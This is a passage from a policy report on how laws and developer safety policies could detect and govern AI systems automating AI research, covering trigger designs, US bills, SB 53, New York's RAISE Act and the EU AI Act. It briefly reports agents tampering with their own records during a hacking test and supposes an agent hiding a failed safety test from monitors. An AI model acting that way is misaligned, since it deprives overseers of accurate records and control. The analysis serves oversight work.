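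The trigger would also fire late. In the scenario calculated earlier from Chan and colleagues' averages, progress reaches twice its starting speed after about nine and a half months and ten times after 17. If a rule required the doubling to last three months before it counted, the trigger would fire in the thirteenth month, when progress would be almost three times its starting speed and less than five months from reaching ten times. A closed loop with returns below 1 might never set off the trigger, although agents inside it could still sabotage the research. Conversely, a company that sped up by buying many more chips could appear to have been sped up by AI.

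Computing power is probably the easiest quantity to check. For a standard language model, the number of operations in training is roughly six times the number of parameters (the adjustable values inside the model) multiplied by the number of tokens it trains on. A model with 100 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens therefore needs

6 × (10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 9 × 10^24 FLOP

A developer knows these figures before training starts, so the rule can apply before the model exists. Ten thousand chips that each perform 4 × 10^14 operations a second take 29 days to reach 10^25 FLOP and 290 days to reach 10^26. The Sanders-Casar bill, described below, uses 10^25. Another Senate bill, S. 2938, uses 10^26, according to Congress Docket, a site that summarises legislation.

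Training compute is a poor measure of research automation. A very large model might do no research, and automated researchers use compute mainly to run models and small experiments, which a limit on the size of a single training run does not cover. OpenAI's Navier–Stokes project used 130 billion tokens. If each token took 2 × 10^11 operations, a rough figure for a model that uses 100 billion parameters per token, the agents needed about 2.6 × 10^22 FLOP in total, nearly 400 times less than 10^25 FLOP.

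Better software also makes a fixed computing-power threshold less effective. Suppose each doubling of software quality halves the computing power needed for a given capability. After nine doublings, which take 17 months in the earlier scenario, a model that once needed 10^25 FLOP would need about 2 × 10^22. A regulator that adjusted the threshold once a year would do so only once or twice in that time. A rule could instead count the computing power that a company devotes to research. Bodkin and colleagues mention a proposal by Lifland and others that would cap this amount and make developers wait before using a new model for AI research. Chan and colleagues suggest that governments confidentially collect data on how companies divide their computing power, perhaps only as industry totals.

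An oversight trigger would be based on how well staff understand their work. In the comprehension audits described earlier, researchers who can't explain their work to an independent auditor would have to stop developing it, and hold back any release that depends on it, until they had fixed the problem. Nobody knows what value of a numerical metric indicates too much risk, and Bodkin and colleagues offer the audits as an answer to this weakness, since a failed audit is easier to interpret.

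This trigger could fire very early, since a strict examiner might fail teams whose research is far from fully automated. Daniel Selsam, a researcher at OpenAI, has written that he barely looks at raw code anymore and that his colleagues are losing both the ability and the will to take ownership of research done by models. The trigger could also miss a closed loop if the few people who watched it understood it well.

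Sampling adds another source of error. If there is one contribution in ten that staff don't understand, an auditor who examines 20 at random has an 88% chance of finding at least one of them. But if the only problem is a single closed loop among 200 contributions, the chance of finding it is 10%. Bodkin and colleagues propose that auditors select important contributions, which should improve those odds.

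### What the bills define

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in September 2026, as S. 5493 in the Senate and H.R. 10538 in the House. The bill would permanently ban artificial superintelligence, which it defines by capability. *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026) reports that a system meets the definition if it can either beat human cognitive performance in most domains or tasks, or plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity.

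Neither part of the definition refers to AI research. A system that was better than any person at AI research but mediocre at everything else would fail the first part and might fail the second, although it might be able to train a successor that met both. The definition therefore covers what a closed loop might eventually produce but largely leaves out the loop itself. The second part is also hard to test, because no regulator can safely observe whether a system could disempower humanity. A regulator would have to rely on simpler tests of abilities such as hacking, persuasion and planning, and someone would have to decide which results were enough.

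The sponsors have worded the first part in two ways. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar's short summary of the bill, covers systems that "match or exceed" human performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks". Their press release, which appears in Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, uses "exceeds" and "most domains", which is closer to Stan's account of the bill text. A model that equals people in programming, mathematics and law arguably matches them across a broad range, but it does not exceed them in most domains. The press release also doesn't specify which humans a system must exceed, and a system might outperform the average adult in most fields years before it outperformed the best specialists.

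The bill's closest wording to self-improvement is in its list of "superintelligence precursor characteristics". Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) reports that these include a system's capacity to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans, or to modify its own functions. Roll Call describes a ban on systems with these characteristics, whereas Stan describes the last one as a warning sign. The difference would be large in practice, since developers already find that models deceive people in tests.

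The phrase "modify its own functions" is both too broad and too narrow for automated research. It is too broad because an agent that rewrites the software tools it works with arguably changes its own functions, and programmers ask for this every day. It is too narrow because it misses a system that trains a separate successor without changing itself. In the press release, Casar instead describes a halt to "the capacity for AI to develop new AI instead of humans", which fits a closed loop much better. The Hong Kong newspaper The Standard reports that the ban would also restrict systems that could help to create superintelligence. That might cover systems that train successors, but it might also cover coding assistants, since they can help too.

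A third definition, of advanced AI systems, sets the scope of the bill's temporary pause. The Standard defines them as systems trained with at least 10^25 integer or floating-point operations, a figure that the head of a new federal department would adjust every year. During the pause, nobody could train, modify or fine-tune such a system. The ban on modification partly makes up for the weakness of a compute threshold. If agents improved a very large existing model with a small amount of extra training, the pause would still apply because the model was already above the threshold. The pause would not cover a loop that worked entirely on smaller models.

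Representative Ro Khanna announced a different approach in the same month, the planned Human Control Over AI Act. Its public wording comes from a summary he gave CNBC. *'Civilizational extinction risk'* (Stan, 2026) relays two prohibitions from that summary. One covers models that recursively self-improve, and the other covers models that independently change their own core objectives, containment or shutdown controls. An inspector could check a system's records for the second kind of change, and ordinary engineering rarely requires an AI system to alter its own shutdown controls without a person.

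The first prohibition depends on a term with no settled meaning. In a television interview reported in IANS's *Congressman Ro Khanna seeks US-China AI treaty*, Khanna explained it as "AI that can train itself" and said that nobody can build it yet. In a passage quoted by Bodkin and colleagues, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, uses the same term for AI's growing ability to build the next generation of AI, which he says "is starting to happen across the industry". Khanna's ban would apply to work that companies are doing now if the term is used as Amodei uses it, but to nothing that exists under Khanna's own definition. A statute could define the term itself, for example as a process in which AI systems train a new model and no person chooses or approves the changes, but that definition would again exempt a process in which a single manager approves them.

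### The thresholds developers have set for themselves

Developers have faced the same problems in their own safety policies, which commit them to take precautions when their models reach certain levels. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets two levels for AI self-improvement. A model reaches "High" if its effect is like giving every OpenAI researcher a very capable mid-career engineer as an assistant, relative to how they worked in 2024. It reaches "Critical" if it can fully automate AI research. OpenAI would accept as evidence either an agent that is better than human research scientists or an acceleration, sustained for several months, in which the company makes a generation's worth of improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024.

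At the High level, OpenAI commits to stronger security controls. At the Critical level, it would halt further development until it had specified safeguards and security good enough for such a model. Using two alternative tests is sensible because the pace test alone would be met very late. In the scenario above, progress takes about 15 months to reach five times its starting speed and only two more to reach ten times. If the fivefold speed had to last for several months, the test would not be met until after progress had passed the tenfold mark. It would be met somewhat sooner if progress had already sped up since 2024.

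The High level is hard to judge from published figures. OpenAI's ratio of agent workdays to human ones doesn't show that each researcher in effect has several assistants, because the two kinds of workday are not equivalent. OpenAI would have to compare what its researchers achieve now with what they would achieve with a human assistant, and nobody has run that experiment.

Google DeepMind also separates acceleration from automation. In the September 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework, the company reaches the acceleration level when it has used a model to speed up AI development substantially beyond historical rates. A model reaches the automation level when it can do all the work of any team at Google that focuses on improving AI, at a roughly comparable total cost. The cost condition excludes a model that could replace a team only at a hundred times the price. But running costs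 have tended to fall, so a model could reach the level without becoming more capable. At either level, Google DeepMind mainly responds by tightening security against theft of the model and writing a case that the risks are acceptable before it uses the model widely inside the company.

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy now uses a threshold based on the pace of improvement. ENTER.CO's *Anthropic*, a Spanish-language news report, gives the threshold as a doubling of the baseline rate of improvement, if the increase is plausibly due to AI. Citing Gizmodo's reading of the policy, it reports that Anthropic would then look for ambitious and possibly unconventional ways to reach unprecedented levels of safety, and would monitor all its internal activities. This response does not include a halt, unlike OpenAI's response to its Critical level. Outsiders would also find it difficult to show that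 Anthropic had broken a promise to look for ways to improve safety.

In a September 2026 system card, the safety document that accompanies a model, Anthropic reported no sustained doubling of pace attributable to AI. On 2 November it amended its S-1, the document a company files with the US financial regulator before selling shares to the public. According to ENTER.CO, Anthropic warned investors in the amendment that it might imminently meet its definition, and based the warning more on expectations about future models than on current ones. UA.News' *Anthropic may soon reach the AI self-improvement threshold* adds that Anthropic had not found any current model to be past the threshold but was still evaluating the data.

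The two statements are compatible, since a threshold can be close without having been crossed. Companies list risks in a prospectus partly to protect themselves against lawsuits from investors, so their lawyers have reason to include events that may never happen. A system card helps to justify the use of a model, which gives a company some reason to understate risks. METR's assessment, published three days after the amendment, is better evidence than either statement because it came from outside the company and used internal data.

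Anthropic's definition can be read in two ways, which affects whether the 1.9-fold rise that METR measured meets the threshold. If the total pace must double and AI must plausibly be the main cause, Anthropic is just short of the threshold on the central estimate and may already be past it. If AI alone must double the pace, the relevant figure is about 1.7, because METR attributed only part of the acceleration to AI. The result also depends on the choice of baseline, since METR has doubts about the period before October 2025. A law that copied Anthropic's wording would leave the developer to settle these questions and so determine whether it has a duty.

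ENTER.CO reports that Anthropic admitted in its amended S-1 that it had in the past failed to identify or appreciate a significant acceleration in its own development until after it had happened. Anthropic has far better data on its progress than a government would, so a regulator that relied on a pace trigger alone should expect to learn of an acceleration late, even from a developer that reported honestly.

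### Five borderline cases

The table applies one concrete version of each trigger to particular cases to show how the triggers differ. "Chip code" means the low-level programs that control how AI chips do arithmetic.

| Case | Capability: the model can complete a research project unaided | Autonomy: every task in the line of research is at AL4 or above | Pace: progress doubles because of AI | Computing power: a training run reaches 10^25 FLOP | Oversight: staff cannot explain the work |
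|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Automated tuning of training settings | No, a simple search program is enough | No, people do the other tasks | No | Yes, if the run is that large | No |
| AI-generated training data | Only if the model that writes the data is that strong | No, if people choose the method and check the results | Unlikely on its own | Yes, if the new model's run is that large | Only if nobody has examined the data |
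| Coding agents under daily human review | Only if the model is that strong | No, if people still direct the design closely | Possible, if the whole company works this way | No, coding is not a training run | No, if reviewers understand what they read |
| Agent that optimises chip code overnight | Not necessarily, a narrow skill is enough | Depends on how the rule defines a line of research | Unlikely on its own | No | Yes, if the company uses code that nobody can explain |
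| Closed loop that trains a successor | Yes, if it does the research well | Yes | Only after months, and only if returns are high | Only if a run is that large | Probably, unless a few people follow it closely |

The compute trigger works poorly at both ends of the table. At any frontier developer, it fires on automated tuning, which engineers have done for many years with programs that have no general intelligence, and it can miss a closed loop that uses smaller models. The pace trigger mostly doesn't fire on ordinary engineering, but it can fire when agents write code under careful human review, and it may fire too late to catch a closed loop. A capability trigger treats the three middle cases alike whenever the same strong model does the work, regardless of how much the supervision differs.

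The autonomy trigger separates the cases best, provided that the developer keeps honest records and someone else decides what counts as a line of research. In the case of the overnight agent, if optimising chip code is its own line of research, every task in it may be at AL4 or above, and the company would have to report a fairly routine job. If it is one task within the training of a new model, the trigger is not met. Having an engineer read and approve the code in the morning lowers that task from AL5 to AL4, but does not change the result under a rule that starts at AL4.

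The wording of the bills gives some odd results in the same cases. An agent that speeds up the chip code on which its own copies run might "modify its own functions", while a closed loop that trains a separate model might not. Khanna's phrase "AI that can train itself" could include a model that writes training data for a later version of itself, already an established practice, although he clearly meant something that doesn't exist yet. Casar's phrase about AI that develops new AI in place of humans excludes the first four cases and includes the loop. It fits best of the three, but because it tests for "capacity", it would also cover a model that could run such a loop even if its owner never let it.

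### Whether a workable line exists

Some researchers doubt that any definition would work. Field, Douglas and Krueger surveyed 25 AI researchers in a study that Bodkin and colleagues cite. Fourteen ranked automated AI research as a serious or primary risk, yet respondents were sceptical of red lines for it. One said that the more concrete a line is, "the more decoupled it becomes" from the risk of an intelligence explosion. The table partly supports this. Computing power is the most concrete trigger but has the weakest connection to automated research, and the triggers with a stronger connection depend on judgement.

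Dean Ball, a writer on AI policy, makes a related argument in Hyperdimensional's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part II)*. He takes the possibility of an intelligence explosion seriously but doubts that officials could design effective standards for AI systems or the companies that build them. He thinks trying would probably make safety worse. He adds that more advanced AI will change both what standards can achieve and what they should require. He would have private experts verify whether companies keep their own safety commitments and report to the government on the effects of automated research.

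Ball's argument is stronger against rules on how to do research than against a trigger for reporting. An official who receives a report doesn't need to know how best to supervise an agent. Ball's verifiers would also need an agreed definition of automated research to report on it consistently. But he is right that a definition can go out of date quickly, which is a reason to let a regulator revise thresholds without a new statute.

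The usual answer to the objection is to combine triggers, so that one makes up for another's weaknesses. Chan and colleagues recommend this for their metrics, giving the example of a company where AI plays a growing part in high-stakes decisions while defects in AI-generated work increase. Either trend might be harmless by itself, but together they suggest that people are handing over decisions to systems that make more mistakes.

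How much a combination of triggers helps depends on how many must fire. Suppose, for illustration, that each of three triggers has a 30% chance of missing a closed loop and a 10% chance of firing on a harmless project, and that their errors are independent.

| Rule applies when | Chance of missing the closed loop | Chance of a false alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Any one trigger fires | 3% | 27% |
| At least two fire | 22% | 3% |
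| All three fire | 66% | 0.1% |

No combination of triggers removes the trade-off between false alarms and missed loops, but a law can strike a different balance for each duty. If the duty is to file a short confidential report, a false alarm does little harm, and any one trigger could be enough. If the duty is to stop work, a false alarm could delay a company by months, so a legislature might require two triggers and accept that the rule would miss about one loop in five.

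The assumption of independent errors is the weakest part of the calculation. A developer that misrepresents who approved a training run may well misrepresent what its staff understood, and then the autonomy and oversight triggers fail together. A combination therefore works better if its parts draw on separate evidence, such as tests run by outsiders, computing records from a data centre and interviews with staff. A company that conceals a slow loop on small models could still avoid every trigger. At a large developer that keeps ordinary records, the autonomy trigger combined with either outside tests or audits of staff understanding would probably work well enough for a reporting requirement. Nobody has tested such a combination on a real developer, and the case for using one to enforce a ban is weaker.

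Someone must also have the authority to interpret a rule's threshold. When OpenAI released a coding model called GPT-5.3-Codex in February 2026, California law already required the company to follow its own published safety policy. Within a day, The Midas Project, an AI safety group, accused OpenAI of breaking that law. Ball takes no side on the accusation in Hyperdimensional. He says the policy was ambiguous and no trusted institution existed to settle what it meant, so the two sides argued about it online.

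## What existing laws require of automated research inside developers

The California law behind that dispute is the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it in September 2025 as a compromise, a year after he vetoed a stricter bill, SB 1047. According to CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026), SB 1047 would have required outside safety audits and a way to shut models down. SB 53 mainly requires companies to disclose information.

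How much a government could learn about automated research from SB 53 or any similar law depends on whether the law applies to a model that only its developer uses, whether it mentions AI research automation, what the developer must report and to whom, and what the authority can do with that information.

### California's SB 53

Most of the duties fall on "large frontier developers". AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an archived copy of the law, defines these as companies with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10^26 FLOP. That total includes compute for later fine-tuning and other material changes. Because the definition includes companies that have only begun training, a developer can't avoid the law by never releasing the model.

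Some duties do depend on release, though. A developer must publish a transparency report when it "deploys" a model, that is, makes it available to a third party. The report may also describe a more restricted model than the one the company's own staff use. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) notes that developers often work internally with "helpful-only" versions, which comply with any request.

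Other provisions apply directly to internal use. A large developer must publish a safety framework that describes how it handles catastrophic risk from using its models internally, including the risk that a model gets around oversight. The framework must also describe how the developer reviews its risk assessments before deciding to use a model "extensively internally". Every three months, the developer must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use.

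None of these provisions mentions AI research automation or treats it differently from any other internal use. The law also doesn't define "extensively", which Kwon and Casper consider a critical gap, since the word could refer to the length of use, the amount of use, or the company's reliance on the results. The law gives the Office of Emergency Services no power to settle the meaning. A court could, but only if the state's Attorney General brought a case.

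SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk narrows the summaries further. It covers only the risk that a model will materially contribute, in a single incident, to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or to over $1 billion in property damage. The model must do this by giving expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, by committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or by evading the control of its developer or user. The last of these is the closest SB 53 comes to defining loss of control. Neither a doubling in the pace of research nor a growing concentration of power meets the definition by itself. A company that had handed all its research to agents that work as intended could truthfully report that it saw no catastrophic risk.

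Only officials with a specific need to know may see the summaries. An earlier version of the bill would have made companies publish their risk assessments for internal models, but amendments removed this requirement and made the summaries confidential, according to a California Legislature analysis. The Attorney General and the Office of Emergency Services may forward incident reports and employees' reports to the governor, the legislature or the federal government, but the clause that allows this does not cover the internal-use summaries. A company can submit summaries on a schedule other than every three months if the schedule is reasonable and the company tells the office in writing.

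Developers must also report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. Most qualifying incidents involve actual harm, such as a loss of control that causes death or injury, and CalMatters says the law sets a high bar. The category most relevant to automated research, which CalMatters does not mention, requires no injury. Under it, a developer must report a model that deceives it to subvert its controls or monitoring, if the deception occurs outside a test designed to provoke it and shows that catastrophic risk has materially increased.

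It is unclear whether this category would include the Hugging Face break-in. The agents tried to tamper with their own records, which looks like deception meant to undermine monitoring. They did so during a test, but the test was of hacking ability rather than deception, so the exception for tests may not apply. The developer would be the first to judge whether the episode showed a material increase in catastrophic risk, and it has an interest in deciding that the episode did not. Advocates of stricter rules want a lower threshold that would clearly include such break-ins.

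Under SB 53, California's Attorney General can sue for up to $1 million per violation, which is 0.2% of annual revenue for a company just above the law's $500 million threshold. An earlier version of the bill set the maximum at $10 million. The law doesn't let any official stop a research project or inspect a laboratory. CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* reports that Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI in November 2026, seeking to hold it legally responsible for cyberattacks by its agents. That suit concerns harm to outsiders, which automated research could go months without causing.

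The law may affect automated research most strongly through companies' own safety policies. A large developer that fails to follow its published framework is liable for a penalty. If the framework OpenAI publishes under SB 53 includes its promise to halt development at the Critical level, breaking that promise would violate California law. But a company may change its framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days, and the requirement to follow a framework does not restrict automated research at a company that never promised to limit it.

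The state might learn more from employees than from the reports. SB 53 forbids developers to punish "covered employees" who tell the authorities about a specific and substantial danger from catastrophic risk, or about a violation of the law. The term includes only people responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. That excludes many of the engineers who hand training work to agents, although they would know the most about how far the automation had gone. California's general whistleblower law still protects them if they report a violation, but not if they report only heavy automation, which isn't a violation.

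### California's newer measures, New York and Illinois

In September 2026, California Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 813, which sets up a system for certifying independent verification organisations. TheWrap's *California Gov. Gavin Newsom Signs Executive Order to Rein in AI* describes these as outside bodies that assess AI systems for safety and risk. A companion law, AB 1405, creates a register of AI auditors and sets standards for their independence. SB 813 could provide California with people qualified to examine automated research, but it doesn't appear to require developers to give them access.

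The best evidence that SB 813 does not require large developers to host verification organisations on site is California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026), which Governor Newsom signed on 18 September. The order asked officials to study such a requirement, which would have made little sense if the law already contained one. It also gave them until 1 May 2027 to publish the criteria for becoming a verification organisation, so the state may not certify any until well into 2027.

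The order imposes no duties on developers and doesn't mention AI research automation. Besides on-site verification, it asked for advice on independent checks of companies' safety documents, a "kill switch" for frontier models, and a wider definition of critical safety incidents that would include recent losses of control. The request for a wider definition suggests that the state doubts whether SB 53 covers them. The experts who responded in November also proposed disclosure of and limits on the use of AI to develop AI, but their recommendations aren't binding.

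New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Kwon and Casper compared it with SB 53 in January 2026 and found nearly identical provisions on internal use, including the confidential quarterly summaries and the undefined word "extensively". They list no duty in either law that is specific to automated research.

New York would hear about incidents sooner, because developers have 72 hours to report them instead of 15 days. It would also have a list of large frontier developers, because each must file a disclosure statement with an office in the Department of Financial Services before it develops, deploys or operates a frontier model in the state, and must renew the statement every two years. Kwon and Casper see this as a partial answer to the problem that regulators can't request information from companies they don't know they regulate. The companies at the frontier are few and well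 known, so the register probably adds little for now. It also doesn't show which models they use internally or for what.

RAISE is weaker in other respects. It has no equivalent of SB 53's whistleblower protections, and it applies only to models that someone develops, deploys or operates at least partly in New York. A company that kept both its research agents and the staff who work with them in other states might be able to avoid it.

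CalMatters counts Illinois among the states with laws similar to SB 53. The Illinois law, SB 315, also provides for audits from 2028. Kwon and Casper criticise California and New York for having no independent way to verify what developers tell them. Audits could help with that, but they would not necessarily reveal more about automated research. If a law doesn't require developers to report how much of their research is done by AI agents, an auditor can confirm that a report is complete and accurate even though it omits this.

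### Internal research under the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act has more detailed rules for the most capable models, but it may not apply to internal use at all. Pistillo (2025), in *Internal deployment in the AI Act*, calls this an open question. The uncertainty can cover a long period of a model's use, since GPT-4, for instance, was available inside OpenAI for six months before its public release.

Most duties under the EU AI Act begin when a company places a system or model on the market, or puts a system into service. Putting a system into service includes supplying it "for own use" in the Union, so an internal research agent could fall under the Act if staff in Dublin used it. This alone would change little, because the heaviest duties for AI systems apply to high-risk uses such as hiring and border control, and the Act's list of these uses does not include AI research.

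The more relevant duties apply to general-purpose AI models with systemic risk, a category meant for the most capable models, and they depend on the model being placed on the market. Kwon and Casper connect this condition to internal use through Recital 97, part of the introductory text that courts use to interpret the Act. The recital treats a model as placed on the market when its provider builds it into a system and puts that system into service. A model needs tools, code and computers to do research, so it has to be part of a larger system. Kwon and Casper conclude that most models in operational use inside a company would therefore fall under the Act.

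Under the same recital, however, the duties for models don't apply when a company uses its own model for purely internal processes that aren't essential for providing a product or service to others and don't affect people's rights. A developer could argue that its research qualifies. The argument is weak for a company that sells models, because it can't offer the next model without the research that produces it. It would be stronger for a developer with no plans to release the results.

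Two provisions of the Act also exclude research. Article 2(6) exempts systems and models that a company develops and uses solely for scientific research and development. Kwon and Casper think the first exemption is meant for work such as safety experiments on models deliberately trained to misbehave, and that it does not cover research aimed at a commercial model. Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development on a system or model before it is placed on the market or put into service.

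Automated research is hard to classify under Article 2(8) because it involves two models: agents running on an existing model build a new one. For the new model, this work is development, so the exclusion plausibly applies. But the existing model is already doing the company's research, so the company has arguably put the system around it into service, in which case the exclusion no longer covers it. The Act's definition of a general-purpose AI model leads to a similar dispute because it leaves out models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. A developer would say that this exactly describes an unreleased model that does research all day. A regulator could reply that the wording refers to research on a model, not to the use of a model as a tool for research on another.

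Pistillo lists the Act's rule on output as another way the Act might cover developers outside Europe. Under that rule, the Act can apply to a foreign company if people use the output of its AI system in the Union. If agents built a model in California and the company later sold it in Europe, the model might count as such output, but Kwon and Casper describe the key boundaries of the Act's scope as untested.

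The voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice sets out how companies whose models fall under the Act can comply with it. The Code addresses automated research more directly than SB 53 does. As Pistillo points out, it lists "capabilities to automate AI research and development" among the sources of systemic risk. It also requires signatories to assess the risk of losing control, meaning that people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. A signatory therefore has to consider whether its model could automate research, but the Code does not require it to report what share of its research the model already does.

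How much the authorities learn about a model depends mainly on whether the company has released it. A signatory must give the EU's AI Office a detailed Model Report, including evaluation results, when it places a model on the market. Kwon and Casper find that for a purely internal model, the office would mostly see the company's safety framework, which describes its procedures at a high level. The main exception is serious incidents, which the company must report throughout a model's life.

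Once a model is on the market, the company must update its report when the model's capabilities materially change. The Code's examples are giving the model access to more tools and running it with more computing power, both of which are likely when a company turns a model into a team of research agents. But the company decides whether a change is material. Kwon and Casper warn that a company could expand a model's role in many small steps and treat each as too minor to report.

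The European Commission has stronger powers than California's Attorney General. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself and require a company to reduce a serious systemic risk. It can also fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with annual revenue of $20 billion, the maximum would be $600 million, compared with $1 million per violation in California. The Commission can have a model withdrawn from the market, but this would not stop the developer from using it internally.

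### Federal policy and China

No federal AI law in the United States requires developers to report automated research. According to Pistillo, a national security memorandum by President Biden told the Department of Commerce to focus its testing on several capabilities, including the ability to automate the development of other models with dangerous capabilities. This instruction created no duty for developers.

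Current federal policy relies on cooperation. Executive Order 14409 provides for developers to share models with the government voluntarily and creates no mandatory licensing. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence of 29 September 2026 is also voluntary. Officials might learn more from a frank conversation under either arrangement than from a quarterly summary filed in California, but neither legally requires developers to disclose anything. Several bills before Congress would replace this approach with legal duties.

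Securities law has already led to a disclosure that these arrangements do not require. In its amended S-1, Anthropic warned that it might soon meet its own threshold for accelerated progress. That warning was public, unlike a confidential summary to a state office. But such filings exist to inform investors, and a private company with no plans to sell shares doesn't have to make them.

China's main regulation on generative AI, the Interim Measures of 2023, applies to services offered to the public in mainland China. It expressly exempts companies that develop or use the technology without offering such a service, so it does not cover internal research.

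### Three months of automated research

Suppose a developer in San Francisco has annual revenue of $20 billion and an unreleased model that took 2 × 10^26 FLOP to train. From 1 January to 31 March 2027, agents running on this model do all of the company's training research, including the training of a successor, without human involvement. The company releases nothing and the agents harm nobody.

| Instrument | What the developer would have to disclose | To whom | Would it have to mention that agents ran the research? |
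|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 (California) | A summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use | Office of Emergency Services, in confidence | No |
| SB 813 and N-9-26 (California) | Nothing | Nobody | No |
| RAISE Act (New York) | A similar summary and a registration statement, if the model is developed or operates partly in New York | An office in the Department of Financial Services | No |
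| SB 315 (Illinois) | Probably much the same as under SB 53, with no audit until 2028 | State authorities | Probably not |
| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | Probably nothing about this model if the company uses it only in California; a signatory's general safety framework | AI Office | No |
| Executive Order 14409 and White House Accord | Nothing, unless the company volunteers it | Federal government | No |
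| Interim Measures (China) | Nothing | Nobody | No |

The summary for California could be very short. If the company had assessed the model in December and found a low catastrophic risk, it could report that conclusion and leave out the agents' role. It could not claim that staff still approved every training run, because SB 53 forbids materially false or misleading statements about how a company manages catastrophic risk. Omissions could also be misleading, so it would be hard to defend a summary that described the company's review process without adding that nobody had followed it since January.

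The company would face greater legal risk if its published framework committed it to human approval of training runs, because it would violate SB 53 as soon as the agents started a run without approval. The Attorney General would still have to learn of the violation, and a confidential summary sent to another office is unlikely to reveal it.

Suppose an agent hides a failed safety test from the company's monitors so that a training run can continue. Under California's SB 53, this might be a reportable incident if it showed a material increase in catastrophic risk. The 15-day reporting period would start only when the company discovered the deception. Companies that supervise their agents less would tend to discover it later, and a company where nobody reviews the research could take a long time.

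The EU would learn more if the company had already been selling the model in Europe. The duties for general-purpose models would then clearly apply, and a signatory to the Code would have to consider whether the agents' new tools and computing power required it to update its Model Report. An honest update would probably be more informative than any other document produced under these instruments. The Code would be more likely to require an update for a model with many outside users than for one that only the company's own agents use.

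The successor could also fall outside SB 53, which covers only models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP. If the agents found a way to match the existing model with half the computing power, they could train its replacement from scratch with only 10^26 FLOP. The company would still be a frontier developer because of its old model, but it would not have to summarise risks from internal use of the replacement, even if the replacement ran all of the company's research. The state could correct this, because California's Department of Technology must recommend updates to the definition of a frontier model every year, starting by 1 January 2027. However, the annual review covers only who falls under the law, not what they must report.

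### Whether current reporting rules miss automated research

In their September paper, Chan and colleagues concluded that mandatory reporting rules either do not adequately cover internal AI research or do not specify which indicators companies must report. For example, SB 53 and the RAISE Act clearly apply to internal use, but a developer can comply without giving any figure for how much of its research is automated. The EU's Code explicitly mentions automated research, but the detailed reports it requires mostly concern models on the market. In November, Pistillo and colleagues similarly found that existing and proposed frameworks largely do not require specific information about the handover of research to agents.

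Their conclusion needs some qualification. The Code lists more tools and more computing power to run a model as examples of material change. These are rough indicators of how much a company relies on agents, although the company decides when they count as material. SB 53 can also make a company's own threshold for automated research legally binding. Neither gives a government comparable figures from several developers, which it would need to judge how far the industry as a whole has automated its research.

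Kwon and Casper also see a weakness in the timing of the reports. In their example, a company assesses a system in January, then fine-tunes it and connects it to new tools every day in February, so the assessment is out of date by March. This is a serious problem for oversight, because an agent could do a lot of damage in three months. It matters less for tracking the pace of progress. In the scenario calculated earlier from Chan and colleagues' averages, progress speeds up by only about a fifth in the first three months, so quarterly reports would arrive in time to give a warning. The reports would have to include measurements of pace or automation, but SB 53 already provides a recipient, a schedule, confidentiality and a penalty for failing to file, which is most of what such a requirement would need.

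## Proposals to require disclosure to governments

In 2026, two members of Congress, a California state agency and several groups of researchers proposed ways for governments to get such measurements. Most of the proposals would require developers to inform a government body but not to get its permission. The proposals differ a lot in how much a developer could withhold.

### The parts of a reporting duty

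A reporting law has to settle what triggers the duty to report, what the report contains, who receives it and when, who else may read it, who checks it, and what the government does with it. A poor choice on one of these points can cancel out good choices on the others. For example, a detailed report achieves little if it arrives after the research is over or goes to an office where nobody can interpret it.

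A simple rule could require every large developer to report on a schedule, however little of its research is automated, which would give the government a baseline from before automation increases. Chan and colleagues would reserve the stronger reporting and auditing requirements for companies whose systems are at the frontier of AI research ability or exceed some threshold of that ability. Under a frontier test, a company that fell behind its rivals would no longer be covered, even if its systems could still run a closed loop. A fixed threshold would still cover that company, and would apply to more companies each year as the ability spread.

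The timing of reports matters most when a company changes its practices suddenly. Suppose a developer hands the training of its next model to AI agents on 10 January. If its report for the first quarter is due at the end of April, the government would learn of the change 110 days later. If the developer also had to report major changes within 48 hours, the government would know by 12 January.

*Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development*, an April 2025 paper by Joshua Clymer and colleagues, proposes four safeguards. One would require developers to quickly tell their home governments about any potentially catastrophic risk that arose from new capabilities. A developer would have to recognise the risk before reporting it, and a company that had stopped reviewing its agents' work might miss it. Governments therefore have good reason to also want scheduled reports, which companies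 would submit whether or not they saw any danger.

### The Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act

George Whitesides, a California Democrat, and Pat Harrigan, a North Carolina Republican, introduced the Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act in the House of Representatives on 27 August 2026. According to OurCongress' *H.R. 10180* (2026), the House referred it to the Committee on Science, Space, and Technology. The bill was still in committee in September, when a summary on PRIA's legislation-tracking site, *Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act*, listed Harrigan as the only cosponsor. It will lapse unless it becomes law before the current Congress ends in early January 2027.

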